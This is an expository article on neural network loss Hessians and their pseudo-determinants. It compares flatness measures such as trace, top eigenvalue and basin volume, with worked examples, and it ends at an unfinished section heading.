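# The Hessian of Neural Network Loss and Its Pseudo-Determinant as a Measure of Flatness and Volume

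## The Hessian, the pseudo-determinant and the meanings of flatness

The Hessian of a neural network's training loss is the matrix of the loss's second derivatives with respect to the network's parameters. At the end of training, it describes how fast the loss rises in each direction away from the solution. Its pseudo-determinant, the product of its nonzero eigenvalues, combines those rates into one number, which is related to the volume of nearby parameter settings that do almost as well. Since the 1990s, some researchers have held that solutions in "flat" parts of the loss, where this volume is large, make fewer errors on new data. Whether they are right depends a good deal on what "flat" means, and the literature uses the word for at least five different quantities.

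### The loss near a minimum

A neural network turns an input x into an output f(θ, x). Here θ stands for the parameters, all n of the network's adjustable numbers, taken together as one point in n-dimensional space. Training uses N examples, each an input xᵢ with a correct answer yᵢ, and the training loss is the average error over them:

L(θ) = (1/N) Σᵢ ℓ(f(θ, xᵢ), yᵢ)

The function ℓ measures the error in a single output, and for squared loss it is ½(f − y)². Gradient descent changes θ in small steps that reduce L until θ reaches or comes close to a minimum θ*, where L is no higher than at any neighbouring point.

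Low training loss is only a means to low error on new data. The generalisation gap is the difference between a network's error on new data and its error on the training data. Modern networks often have more parameters than training examples, so they can fit the training data perfectly in many ways, some of which do badly on new data. Wu, Zhu and E (2017), in *Towards Understanding Generalization of Deep Learning*, deliberately produced such solutions by adding wrongly labelled images to the training objective. The resulting networks fit the original training images but did badly on the test set. The training loss is about the same at the good and the bad minima, so it can't explain the difference in test performance, but the shape of the loss around each minimum might.

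A Taylor expansion gives that shape to second order. Take a small step v away from θ*. The first-order term is the gradient times v, and the gradient is zero at a minimum, which leaves

L(θ* + v) ≈ L(θ*) + ½ vᵀHv

where H is the Hessian, the n-by-n matrix with entries ∂²L/∂θᵢ∂θⱼ. Because H is symmetric it has n perpendicular eigenvectors, and a step of length t along the i-th of them raises the loss by ½λᵢt². So the eigenvalue λᵢ is the curvature of the loss in that direction. At a true minimum no eigenvalue is negative, since a negative one would mean there was still a way down.

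Suppose there are two parameters and the Hessian's eigenvalues are 100 and 1. A step of 0.1 in the first direction raises the loss by 0.5, as does a step of 1 in the second. The contour lines are ellipses ten times as long as they are wide, like those of a narrow valley. If the second eigenvalue drops to 0, the valley floor is level in the second-order approximation, and the ellipses become pairs of parallel lines.

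Real networks fit this picture imperfectly. In *Empirical Analysis of the Hessian of Over-Parametrized Neural Networks*, Sagun, Evci and colleagues (2017) computed the full Hessian for small networks and found some negative eigenvalues even after training had stopped making progress. These were much smaller in size than the largest positive ones, but they mean that training had not quite reached a minimum. The Hessian may also not exist at some minima if the network uses the activation function ReLU(t) = max(0, t), which has a kink at zero. In *On the geometry of flat minima*, Josz (2025) gives the example (x₂ReLU(x₁) + x₃ − 1)², which has minima at x₁ = 0 where the gradient exists but the Hessian does not.

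### The two parts of the Hessian

The network's output sits inside the loss function, so the chain rule splits the Hessian in two. For one example the first derivative is ℓ′∇f. Differentiating again and averaging over the examples gives

H = (1/N) Σᵢ ℓᵢ″ ∇fᵢ∇fᵢᵀ + (1/N) Σᵢ ℓᵢ′ ∇²fᵢ

The first sum is the Gauss-Newton matrix. It contains only the gradients of the network's outputs, and for the usual convex choices of ℓ it has no negative eigenvalues. The second sum contains the second derivatives of the outputs, each weighted by ℓᵢ′. For squared loss, ℓᵢ″ is 1 and ℓᵢ′ is fᵢ − yᵢ, the error on example i. If the network fits every example exactly, these errors are zero, so the second sum vanishes and H equals (1/N)JᵀJ, where the rows of J are the output gradients.

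The second sum is small near a perfect fit. For a loss averaged over examples, *Stochastic and Noisy Oracles in Smooth Continuous Optimization* (2026), a review of optimisation methods, bounds the sum's norm by the average absolute error times an upper bound on the second derivatives of the outputs.

A network with two parameters and one training example illustrates all of this. Let the output be ab and the target 1, so that L = ½(ab − 1)². The output gradient is (b, a). At a = b = 1 the fit is perfect, and the Hessian is the 2-by-2 matrix of ones. Its eigenvalues are 2, along the direction (1, 1), and 0, along (1, −1). At a = b = 1.1 the error is 0.21. The Gauss-Newton part still has no curvature along (1, −1), but the second part contributes −0.21 there because the fit is imperfect, so the Hessian has a negative eigenvalue.

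The zero eigenvalue at a = b = 1 means only that the loss is flat to second order along (1, −1). Moving in a straight line to a = 1 + t and b = 1 − t raises the loss by ½t⁴. The loss stays at exactly zero along the curve ab = 1, which bends away from that line.

Many studies drop the second part of the Hessian. Dauphin, Agarwala and Mobahi (2024), in *Neglected Hessian component explains mysteries in Sharpness regularization*, argue that this is a mistake when the fit is still imperfect. The Gauss-Newton matrix is the Hessian of the loss when a linear approximation replaces the network, so all the second-order information about the network itself is in the second part. Dauphin and colleagues trained image classifiers with ReLU and with GELU, a smoothed relative of ReLU, and both reached 76.8% test accuracy on the ImageNet dataset. Adding a penalty on the size of the gradient improved the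 GELU networks but made the ReLU networks worse. They attribute the difference to the second part, whose diagonal is zero for ReLU in practice.

Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct class. Its second derivative is not the constant ℓ″ = 1 but the matrix diag(p) − ppᵀ, where p is the vector of predicted probabilities. This matrix shrinks to zero as the prediction approaches certainty, and *Grokking or Glitching?* (2026) proves that the largest eigenvalue of the whole Hessian then goes to zero as well. Low measured curvature in a classifier may therefore reflect little more than its confidence on the training set.

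The split also explains why zero eigenvalues are so common. For a network with a single output, each example adds a rank-1 matrix to the Gauss-Newton sum, so the sum has rank at most N. As Sagun and colleagues point out, at least n − N of its eigenvalues are therefore zero. If a network with a million parameters fits 50,000 examples perfectly under squared loss, its Hessian has at least 950,000 zero eigenvalues.

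### Determinant and pseudo-determinant

The determinant of H is the product of all its eigenvalues, so a single zero makes it zero. For the networks just described it is useless as a way of comparing minima. The pseudo-determinant, written pdet H, leaves the zeros out. For the diagonal matrix diag(2, 2, 0),

det = 2 × 2 × 0 = 0, and pdet = 2 × 2 = 4.

If no eigenvalue is zero, the two agree. If every eigenvalue is zero there is nothing to multiply, and by convention pdet is 1. Holbrook (2018), in *Differentiating the pseudo determinant*, proves a formula that gets to the same number through ordinary determinants:

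pdet H = lim δ→0 det(H + δI) / δⁿ⁻ʳ

Here r is the rank of H, the number of nonzero eigenvalues, and I is the identity matrix. Adding δI adds δ to every eigenvalue, so the n − r zero eigenvalues each become δ, and dividing by δⁿ⁻ʳ cancels their product. The other eigenvalues return to their original values as δ tends to 0. For diag(2, 2, 0), the ratio is (2 + δ)²δ/δ, which tends to 4.

*Cauchy-Binet for Pseudo-Determinants* (2013) notes that pdet is also, up to sign, the last nonzero coefficient of the characteristic polynomial, the polynomial whose roots are the eigenvalues. In the example, this polynomial is x³ − 4x² + 4x, so pdet is again 4.

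The pseudo-determinant jumps when an eigenvalue reaches zero. Holbrook considers a matrix equivalent to diag(1, j). For nonzero j its pseudo-determinant is j, which approaches 0 as j does, but at j = 0 the pseudo-determinant is 1. In practice, someone has to decide whether to treat a computed eigenvalue of 10⁻⁸ as zero, and the choice changes the pseudo-determinant by a factor of a hundred million.

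The pseudo-determinant also depends on the scale of the loss. Doubling the loss doubles every eigenvalue and multiplies pdet by 2ʳ, where r is the number of eigenvalues in the product. So the ½ in the squared loss matters, but papers don't always treat it consistently. Wu and colleagues, for example, define the squared loss without the ½ and then write its Hessian as though the ½ were there. This inconsistency does no harm when r is the same for every network. But when two Hessians have different ranks, a change of scale can reverse which one has the larger pseudo-determinant.

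### What "flat" has meant

Hochreiter and Schmidhuber gave the original definition in *Flat Minima* (1997), calling a minimum flat if it belongs to a large connected region of weights over which the error hardly changes. This defines flatness by volume, without reference to eigenvalues. They thought such regions desirable because their weights can be specified with less precision, and so with fewer bits.

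*Simplifying Neural Nets by Discovering Flat Minima*, an earlier conference paper by Hochreiter and Schmidhuber, describes a workable way to measure flatness. They counted weights as acceptable if the error stayed below a fixed tolerance. Measuring the whole connected region of acceptable weights was too hard, so they fitted a box inside it, with edges parallel to the weight axes, and trained the network to enlarge the box while reducing the error.

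They estimate the box's width along each weight from the gradients of the outputs. One term in their objective is half the sum of the logarithms of the squared output gradients, with one logarithm for each weight. In later terms, this is half the log determinant of a Gauss-Newton matrix with its off-diagonal entries set to zero, so curvature was a way of estimating volume from the start.

Later work mostly kept curvature as a measure of flatness and dropped volume. *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning* (2016), which made sharpness a popular subject again, treated the size of the Hessian's eigenvalues as the natural description of sharpness. Because finding the eigenvalues took too much computation, it instead used the largest loss within a small neighbourhood of the solution. In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (2017), Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues formally defined the flat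 region's volume, the largest loss in a ball around the minimum, and the two common eigenvalue summaries. They criticised all of these measures because rescaling a network's layers changes their values without changing what the network computes.

The table lists the main measures of flatness and their values at two hypothetical minima, with Hessians diag(100, 0.01) and diag(2, 2). In both cases, the loss is an exactly quadratic function of two parameters. A large volume indicates flatness, as does a small value of any other measure in the table.

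| Measure | What it rewards | diag(100, 0.01) | diag(2, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volume of the connected region with loss less than ε above the minimum (ε = 0.5) | Room in all directions taken together | 3.14 | 1.57 |
| Largest eigenvalue | A gentle slope in the single steepest direction | 100 | 2 |
| Trace, the sum of the eigenvalues | A small average rise under random noise in the parameters | 100.01 | 4 |
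| Log determinant, or log pseudo-determinant if some eigenvalues are zero | A small product of curvatures, so that very flat directions can make up for steep ones | 0 | 1.39 |
| Worst rise in loss within a ball of fixed radius (radius 0.1) | Safety against the most damaging small step | 0.5 | 0.01 |

Which minimum is flatter depends on the measure. The first, a long thin valley with twice the area of the second, is flatter by volume and log determinant, but the second is much flatter by the other three measures. A finding that "flat minima generalise better" is therefore incomplete without the name of the measure used.

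Some of the measures are closely related. If the loss is quadratic within a ball of radius ρ around the minimum, its largest rise there is ½λₘₐₓρ², where λₘₐₓ is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, so for a small ball the largest rise and λₘₐₓ are equivalent measures. Dinh and colleagues also divide the rise by one plus the loss at the minimum, which changes nothing when that loss is zero.

Wu and colleagues come closer to the pseudo-determinant by summing the logarithms of the Hessian's k largest eigenvalues and treating the total as an inverse measure of volume. They are estimating the volume of the basin of attraction, which is the set of starting points from which gradient descent ends at the minimum. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the estimate is rough. A basin can extend well outside the low-loss region, and curvature at the minimum is a poor guide to how far.

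Papers from 2026 still rely on the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian. *Conjugate Learning Theory* (2026) describes it as a common working measure of flatness. *Do Flatter Minima Drive Better Generalization?* (2026) uses it to track sharpness during grokking, the jump in test accuracy that some networks show long after they have fitted the training data. *Closed-Form Steepest Descent Direction toward Flat Minima* (2026) trains small classifiers to reduce an upper bound on it.

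In *Flatness After All?*, Shoham, Mor-Yosef and Avron (2025) accept that networks can generalise even when the Hessian's trace or top eigenvalue is arbitrarily large. They propose using the Hessian's soft rank instead, which is roughly a smoothed count of its non-negligible eigenvalues.

Josz doubts that any summary of the Hessian can adequately measure flatness. His example is the function x₂² + x₁²x₂⁴, which is minimized everywhere on the line x₂ = 0. The Hessian's eigenvalues are 2 and 0 at every point of that line, so the largest eigenvalue, the trace and the pseudo-determinant are all 2 and don't distinguish one minimum from another. But the coefficient of x₂⁴ is zero at x₁ = 0 and grows on either side, which makes the origin the flattest minimum. Gradient descent with slowly shrinking steps ends up at the origin.

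## How the nonzero eigenvalues set the volume of a low-loss region

In Josz's example, x₂² + x₁²x₂⁴, the Hessian misses a real difference between minima, but that difference has almost no effect on volume. With a loss threshold of ε = 0.01, the low-loss region is 0.2 wide at x₁ = 0 and 0.199 wide at x₁ = 1, and the relative difference vanishes as ε shrinks. To leading order, the nonzero eigenvalues determine the region's width, and its volume depends on them only through their product. This is the main argument for using the pseudo-determinant to measure volume. The argument is incomplete because the product doesn't measure how far the region extends in the directions where the Hessian is zero.

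### The ellipsoid when no eigenvalue is zero

Suppose first that every eigenvalue is positive. Describe a step away from the minimum by its distances t₁, …, tₙ along the Hessian's eigenvectors. In the quadratic approximation, the loss stays within ε of its minimum if

½(λ₁t₁² + … + λₙtₙ²) ≤ ε

Moving along the i-th eigenvector alone, the step reaches the boundary at tᵢ = √(2ε/λᵢ). The region is an ellipsoid with these n distances as its radii. Since an ellipsoid is a unit ball stretched by a different factor along each axis, its volume is that of the ball times all the factors:

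Volume = Vₙ × √(2ε/λ₁) × … × √(2ε/λₙ) = Vₙ(2ε)^(n/2) / √det H

Here Vₙ = π^(n/2)/Γ(n/2 + 1) is the volume of the unit ball in n dimensions, which is 2 for n = 1, π for n = 2 and 4π/3 for n = 3. *The Role of Symmetry in Optimizing Overparameterized Networks* (Sareen, Pedramfar and colleagues, 2026) obtains the same formula by changing variables so that the ellipsoid becomes the unit ball. Vivek Hebbar's forum post *Hessian and Basin volume*, an introduction to the subject for researchers, also starts from this formula.

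Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

log Volume = log Vₙ + (n/2) log 2ε − ½ Σᵢ log λᵢ

Each eigenvalue λᵢ contributes −½ log λᵢ to the log of the volume. Dividing an eigenvalue by 4 therefore doubles the volume, whether it falls from 100 to 25 or from 0.04 to 0.01. Dividing all n of them by 4 multiplies the volume by 2ⁿ, which is about 10³⁰¹ for a thousand parameters. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) concludes from gaps of this kind that even a crude estimate of volume is useful if the minima differ by more than the estimate's error.

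The formula is accurate only if the quadratic approximation holds throughout the low-loss region. Wu, Du and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Loss Landscapes of Neural Network Models in Solving Partial Differential Equations*, summed the logarithms of the largest eigenvalues to compare two ways of training networks on Poisson's equation. They warn that the neighbourhood in which the approximation holds could be very small. Directions with small eigenvalues are the most vulnerable to this error, because the formula assigns them the longest radii. For example, if the loss in one direction is 0.005t² + t⁴, the eigenvalue is 0.01 and the formula gives a radius of 10 at ε = 0.5, but the quartic term reduces the true radius to 0.84.

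### The product and the sum

The trace is the sum of the eigenvalues and the determinant is their product, so minima with the same trace can have low-loss regions of very different volumes. For example, take two minima with two parameters each, one with curvatures (1, 1) and the other with (1.99, 0.01). Both have a trace of 2, but their determinants are 1 and 0.0199, so the second region has 1/√0.0199, or about 7.1, times the area of the first. It is 29% shorter than the first in its steep direction but ten times as long in its shallow direction.

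Repeating each pair of eigenvalues 1,000 times gives two minima with 2,000 parameters each. The traces are still equal, but the volumes differ by a factor of about 10⁸⁵⁰.

The trace gives a lower bound on the volume. Positive numbers with a fixed sum have the largest product when they are all equal, so det H is at most (tr H/n)ⁿ, and the volume is at least Vₙ(2εn/tr H)^(n/2). A small trace therefore rules out a very small region, but a large trace doesn't imply a small one, because a single steep direction can make the trace large while the other directions keep the region large.

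According to Shoham and colleagues, the trace is nevertheless the leading measure of flatness in recent work. Hebbar attributes this to convenience, since the average second derivative in random directions is proportional to the trace and very easy to estimate. The post calls the trace "simply the wrong measure" and complains that most published measures of flatness and volume actually track it. This criticism is correct for volume, but the trace is still the right measure of how much random noise in the parameters would raise the loss.

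The two measures also give different results in ordinary networks. Sareen and colleagues study splitting a hidden unit with incoming weight w and outgoing weight a into two units. Each copy keeps w, and the outgoing weights become αa and (1 − α)a, which add up to a, so the network's output doesn't change. They prove that the split multiplies the pseudo-determinant by 2(α² + (1 − α)²), which equals 1 for an even split.

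The trace can fall even when the pseudo-determinant stays the same. Suppose the Hessian for (w, a) is diag(4, 1). After an even split, the nonzero eigenvalues are 2 and 2, so their product is still 4 but their sum has dropped from 5 to 4. The minimum is now flatter as measured by the trace, but the volume of the low-loss region's cross-section is unchanged. When Sareen and colleagues trained small networks to reproduce a smaller one exactly, the measured trace and pseudo-determinant agreed with their predictions to within 0.03%.

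### Cross-section times extent

A zero eigenvalue makes the radius √(2ε/λᵢ) infinite. When a network has many more parameters than training examples, its Hessian usually has zero eigenvalues, for the reasons of rank given earlier. Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025) point out in *From Global to Local* that the ellipsoid formula then fails altogether, including its prediction that volume shrinks as ε^(n/2).

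For example, the loss L = x₁² + x₂² in three dimensions has Hessian diag(2, 2, 0), with pseudo-determinant 4. Every point on the x₃ axis is a minimum, and the low-loss region L ≤ ε is a cylinder around that axis. Its cross-section is the disc x₁² + x₂² ≤ ε, with area πε. Applying the ellipsoid formula to the two nonzero eigenvalues gives the same area, V₂ × 2ε/√4 = πε. A section of the cylinder of length ℓ has volume πεℓ, and the whole cylinder has infinite volume.

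The pseudo-determinant determines the cross-sectional area, πε, but not the length ℓ. Suppose one such valley has pseudo-determinant 4 and length 1, and another has pseudo-determinant 400 and length 100. The second has a cross-section one tenth as large but ten times the volume.

Suppose the minima of a real network form a smooth, possibly curved surface M of dimension n − r, and that at each point of M the loss curves upwards in all r perpendicular directions. Such a loss is called Morse–Bott along M. Squared loss often has this structure when the network can fit its data perfectly, since each of the N examples imposes one equation f(θ, xᵢ) = yᵢ, and each equation normally removes one dimension. Cooper argues in *The loss landscape of overparameterized neural networks* (2018) that, for smooth networks, an arbitrarily small change to the data makes the set of perfect fits either empty or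 a smooth surface of dimension n − N. *A new algorithmic approach for finding flat minima* (2026) proves that squared loss is Morse–Bott along such a surface wherever the N equations are independent to first order, in which case r = N.

The volume follows in two steps. At a point p of M, the eigenvectors with eigenvalue zero are exactly the directions along the surface, which leaves the r others perpendicular to it. A perpendicular slice through the low-loss region is therefore an r-dimensional ellipsoid of volume Vᵣ(2ε)^(r/2)/√pdet H(p). Adding up the slices over the whole surface gives

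Volume ≈ Vᵣ(2ε)^(r/2) × ∫_M pdet H(p)^(−½) dp

where dp is a small piece of M's own area, or of its length if M is a curve.

If M bends, neighbouring slices are closer together on the inside of the bend and farther apart on the outside. Ievlev (2026), in *Laplace Asymptotics near Stratified Minimum Sets*, gives the factor that corrects for this. It equals 1 on M and differs from 1 roughly in proportion to the distance from M. The slices extend only a distance of order √ε, so the factor tends to 1 as ε → 0. For a ring around a circle of radius R, the inside and outside effects cancel exactly, and the region between radii R − w and R + w has area 4πRw, which is the circumference 2πR times the width 2w.

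Ievlev's results can also be used to check the constant. For large z, the integral of exp(−z(L − L*)) over parameter space, where L* is the minimum loss, approaches (2π/z)^(r/2) times the same integral over M. Ievlev recalls a general rule that if a region's volume is Cε^α for small ε, the integral over parameter space is CΓ(α + 1)z^(−α) for large z. Setting α = r/2 and solving for C gives Vᵣ2^(r/2) times the integral over M, which agrees with the slicing argument.

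For example, in the two-parameter network from the previous section, with output ab and target 1, the minima with positive weights form the curve ab = 1, where the single nonzero eigenvalue is a² + b². The width of the low-loss region across the curve is 2√(2ε)/√(a² + b²). At ε = 0.005, the width is 0.14 at (1, 1) but 0.02 at (10, 0.1), although both points compute the same output. The curve's length per unit of log a is √(a² + b²), which cancels the square root in the width. The area between a = a₀ and a = a₁ is therefore 2√(2ε) log(a₁/a₀), or about 0.46 from a = 1 to a = 10. Each tenfold increase in a adds the same area again, so the total area is infinite.

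The pseudo-determinant at one point of the curve is not enough to recover the 0.46. Using a single point causes a smaller error in the split-unit network of Sareen and colleagues, where the surface of minima contains a segment of length √2|a| running from α = 0 to α = 1. If the cross-section at an even split is set to 1, it shrinks to 1/√2 at the ends, and its integral along the segment is √2 log(1 + √2)|a|, or 1.25|a|. Multiplying the length by the cross-section in the middle would give 1.41|a|, and using the cross-section at either end would give 1.00|a|.

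The same weighting determines where along M a randomly drawn low-loss point is likely to fall. Masiha, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Superquantile-Gibbs Relaxation for Minima-selection in Bilevel Optimization*, draw points with probability proportional to exp(−L/τ). As τ goes to zero, the probability concentrates on M, the surface of minima, with a density proportional to pdet(H)^(−½). On a bounded piece of the curve ab = 1, intervals of equal length in log a are then equally likely. The Bayesian argument for generalisation starts from the same integral.

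The Morse–Bott condition can fail. *Geometry and Local Recovery of Global Minima of Two-layer Neural Networks* (2023) divides the perfect solutions of a two-layer network into branches, and proves that the loss is Morse–Bott along some of them, given enough training examples, and not along others. The condition fails, for example, when a unit is split. The new Hessian has one zero eigenvalue for shifting outgoing weight from one copy to the other, and a second for a combined change in the two incoming weights. The loss rises in the second direction, but only as the fourth power of the distance. Sareen and colleagues therefore include in their volume an additional factor proportional to ε^(1/4), which cannot be obtained from a product of Hessian eigenvalues.

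### Minima of different rank

If a network has several separate surfaces of minima, the volume of the low-loss region is the sum of the volumes around each surface. The appendix to *Strong Short Time Asymptotics and Convolution Approximation of the Heat Kernel* (2016) treats the corresponding integrals the same way, adding the contributions of the separate surfaces. For two surfaces with ranks r₁ and r₂, the ratio of the volumes contains the factor ε^((r₁ − r₂)/2). This factor dominates the ratio as ε goes to zero, so nearly all the volume lies around the surface with the lower rank, which has more flat dimensions. For the same reason, *Divergences in spinfoam quantum gravity* (2012), which needs the same kind of integral for a physics problem, keeps only the surfaces of highest dimension.

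In practice, however, the error tolerance ε of a trained network is finite, and the product of the nonzero eigenvalues can then affect the volume more than the rank does. For example, in a space of three parameters, one set of minima might be a flat sheet of area 1 with a single nonzero eigenvalue of 10⁶, and another might be a line of length 1 with two nonzero eigenvalues, both equal to 2.

| Threshold ε | Volume around the sheet (rank 1, pdet 10⁶) | Volume around the line (rank 2, pdet 4) |
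|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 2.8 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.1 × 10⁻² |
| 10⁻⁶ | 2.8 × 10⁻⁶ | 3.1 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 10⁻¹⁰ | 2.8 × 10⁻⁸ | 3.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

The line has about 110 times the volume of the sheet at the loosest threshold, but the sheet has about 90 times the volume of the line at the tightest. The two volumes are equal near ε = 8 × 10⁻⁷. Anyone who argues from dimension alone that the sheet has more volume has to explain why the relevant ε is below that value.

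This also requires the loss to rise quadratically away from both surfaces. Ievlev gives a counterexample from robotics, in which an arm with three joints has to reach a given point. One family of solutions forms a smooth curve, and another solution is isolated at the limit of a joint's movement. The volume around the isolated solution scales with the same power of the precision as the volume around the whole curve, which would be impossible if the error rose quadratically in every direction away from the isolated solution.

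Hitchcock and Hoogland leave out the constant Vᵣ when they write the volume near a non-degenerate minimum as |det H|^(−½)ε^(n/2). This doesn't affect comparisons between minima with the same number of nonzero eigenvalues. When that number differs, the omission can cause a large error, since V₂ is 3.14 and V₁₀₀ is about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁰.

Raw pseudo-determinants can't replace this calculation, because multiplying the loss by k multiplies them by kʳ. For example, the Hessians diag(3, 3, 0) and diag(10, 0, 0) have pseudo-determinants 9 and 10. Doubling the loss changes these to 36 and 20, which reverses their order even though the networks are the same. The volume formula avoids this problem when the threshold is doubled along with the loss, because (2ε)^(r/2) and √pdet H then grow by the same factor. A safe comparison uses the product of the ratios λᵢ/2ε, together with Vᵣ and the extent of M.

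### A Gaussian prior and the damped determinant

The extent is often infinite. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, found this in a digit-recognition network. Several pixel positions are unused in the validation images, so the weights attached to them can take any value without affecting the network's behaviour on those images. Scherlis and Belrose replace ordinary volume with probability under a Gaussian prior, usually the network's initialisation distribution. The size of a region is then the chance that a random initialisation lands inside it, which can't exceed 1.

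In the quadratic approximation this probability has a simple form, provided that a smooth weight replaces the sharp threshold. Let each point count in proportion to exp(−(L − L*)/τ), so that τ takes over the role of ε, and let the prior have standard deviation σ in every direction and be centred on the minimum. The integral then splits into one factor for each eigenvalue:

Πᵢ 1/√(1 + σ²λᵢ/τ) = (τ/σ²)^(n/2) / √det(H + (τ/σ²)I)

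An eigenvalue of zero contributes a factor of 1, because the prior integrates to 1 along that direction. A large eigenvalue contributes roughly √(τ/λᵢ)/σ, which, up to a factor of √2, is the earlier ellipsoid radius in units of σ. If the minimum is not at the centre of the prior, another factor reduces the probability according to the minimum's distance from the centre in the steep directions.

The determinant on the right has a small constant added to every eigenvalue. Hebbar's post recommends a formula of the same type,

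Volume ≈ Vₙ(2ε)^(n/2) / √det(H + (μ + c)I)

where μ is the strength of the weight decay and c is k/σ², with k somewhere around 1. Weight decay is a penalty of ½μ times the squared length of θ, so it really does add μ to every curvature of the loss that the optimiser sees. The constant c stands in for the prior. Hebbar describes the correction as only "somewhat principled" and says that the best value of k remains to be calculated.

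The Gaussian integral suggests that k should shrink with the tolerance for error, because the integral's damping constant, τ/σ², does. If c stays fixed, every direction, flat or not, contributes a factor of √ε, so the volume scales as ε^(n/2) and the advantage of low rank at small ε disappears. Choosing c = 2ε/σ² gives each flat direction a radius of σ and restores the correct power, ε^(r/2).

For a given c, the damped determinant is closely related to the pseudo-determinant. Each of the n − r zero eigenvalues becomes c, and the others hardly change if c is much smaller than all of them, so

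det(H + cI) ≈ cⁿ⁻ʳ × pdet H

This is Holbrook's limit formula with a small constant in place of the limit. For diag(2, 2, 0) and c = 0.01, the exact value is 0.0404 and the approximation gives 0.04. The factor cⁿ⁻ʳ is the same for all minima of equal rank, so the damped determinant and the pseudo-determinant put them in the same order. The factor matters a great deal when ranks differ. For example, diag(3, 3, 0) and diag(10, 0, 0) have nearly equal pseudo-determinants, but with c = 0.01 their damped determinants are 0.091 and 0.0010, so the second region's volume is about 9.5 times larger.

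Damping also removes the need to decide which tiny computed eigenvalues count as zero, because c is much larger than they are, but it requires choosing a value for c.

### Discarding flat directions or damping them

In the comments under Hebbar's post, one reader objected to the damping. The reader argued that zero eigenvalues appear because the basin has zero volume as a subset of parameter space, and that adding a constant just draws a thin ellipse around it. In the reader's view, the number of dimensions matters most, because basins with more dimensions dominate the rest. The reader proposed comparing only the basins with the most dimensions, by discarding their zero eigenvalues and multiplying the others, and gave the example L = x₁² + x₂² in three dimensions.

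A defender of the damped formula replied that this loss is constant in x₃, so the region's thickness in that direction is infinite, not zero. Discarding the direction treats its infinite thickness as 1, which is arbitrary and gives a badly wrong volume if the natural scale of the parameters is far from 1. The initialisation provides a better scale, because only the part of the region where training might start counts towards the volume.

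The reader was mistaken about the volume and about which basins to keep. The reader proposed keeping those whose Hessians have the highest rank, but if extra flat dimensions make the volume larger, the basins to keep are those with the lowest rank. The underlying instinct was still sound, because dimension does dominate as ε goes to zero, and the product of the nonzero eigenvalues is the right quantity to compare among surfaces of equal rank and comparable extent. The defender was right that a cross-section is not a volume, and that comparing cross-sections of different dimension is like comparing a length with an area. But damping gives every flat direction the same length, while real surfaces of minima bend, end and differ in extent. The defender conceded some of this and suggested that higher derivatives or measurements further from the minimum might work better.

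Another comment in the discussion addresses the missing factor. If all the minima of a large network belong to one connected surface, there are no separate basins to compare. One can still compute the cross-section from the Hessian and measure how far the parameters can move along the surface before the network's behaviour on validation data changes. Multiplying the two gives the volume of the part of the valley that belongs to one particular solution. This has an advantage over the volume of the entire valley because, as *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* notes, test loss can vary within a low-loss region. Scherlis and Belrose likewise focus on neighbourhoods where the network's outputs stay close to those of the trained network, rather than those where only the loss stays low.

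## Zero and near-zero eigenvalues, and what they do to the volume

Replacing a tiny eigenvalue with zero can change the pseudo-determinant enormously, and trained networks have many eigenvalues at or near zero, which are often hard to tell apart. A zero eigenvalue can mean that the loss is exactly constant along some curve, or that it rises too slowly to have a nonzero second derivative, and the low-loss region has a different volume in each case.

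### The spectrum of a trained network

Sagun (2016), in *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning*, examined the Hessian's eigenvalues in small networks before and after training. Most were near zero (the bulk), and a few were much larger (the outliers). Sagun linked the bulk to the surplus of parameters and the outliers to the data. Sagun also described the Hessian as "very singular" and warned that theory that assumes a non-singular Hessian needs modification.

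These early networks were tiny. According to *The Full Spectrum of Deepnet Hessians at Scale* (2018), one had two hidden layers of 30 units and was trained on synthetic data, and another had a single hidden layer of 70 units and was trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. The number of outliers often equalled the number of classes, but nobody knew whether this pattern would hold in networks with millions of parameters.

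*An Investigation into Neural Net Optimization via Hessian Eigenvalue Density* (2019) studied larger networks, up to the image classifier Inception V3, by estimating the density of the eigenvalues instead of computing each one. On a digit classifier with 15,910 parameters, the estimated and exact curves almost coincided, with an area of 0.0012 between them. However, the method blurs every eigenvalue into a narrow bell curve, which had a standard deviation of 0.003 in the digit test, so it can show how much of the spectrum is near zero but not how many eigenvalues are exactly zero.

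*Investigating the Overlooked Hessian Structure* (Tang, Gu and colleagues, 2025) reports that the Hessian eigenvalues of well-trained image networks and language models follow a power law. If their sizes decline that smoothly, there may be no natural gap separating the eigenvalues that matter from the rest.

The largest model studied so far is OpenAI's open-weight, 120-billion-parameter language model. Granziol and Juarev (2026), in *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale*, estimated its spectrum on Wikipedia text and found extremely large negative eigenvalues, which they interpret as a sign that the model has not memorised the text. They ran only ten steps of the Lanczos algorithm, which produces one eigenvalue estimate per step, so ten numbers represent 120 billion eigenvalues. They call the plot "only indicative", but it suggests that the model is far from a minimum of the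 loss on this text, in which case no product of eigenvalues measures the volume of a low-loss region.

Granziol and Juarev found a more familiar spectrum for Pythia-160M, a much smaller language model, on a sample of its training data. The spectrum had clear outliers and hardly changed when they used 30 times as much data. But the outliers depended on the step between the two nearby points at which the method compares gradients. They were visible with steps of 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³, while at 10⁻⁵ or 10⁻² the spectrum looked like that of a random matrix.

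In *How Noise Affects the Hessian Spectrum in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, Wei and Schwab (2019) explain the small negative eigenvalues that Sagun and colleagues found. They consider a valley with a level floor and walls that vary in steepness along it. For example, let L = ½(2 − s²)t², where s is the position along the floor and t is the distance from it. At s = t = 0, the eigenvalues are 2 and 0. If training stops slightly up the wall, at s = 0 and t = 0.1, the loss is 0.01 and the second derivative along the valley is −t², or −0.01. Both are proportional to t², so the negative eigenvalue shrinks at the same rate as the loss.

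Wei and Schwab tested this on a digit classifier with 6,220 parameters, using different learning rates and batch sizes to make it settle at different losses. The sum of the negative eigenvalues was almost proportional to the loss. If the walls of the valley get steeper instead, the same mechanism produces small positive eigenvalues. Part of the measured bulk may therefore consist of directions that would have zero curvature if training had reached the valley floor.

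### Exactly flat directions

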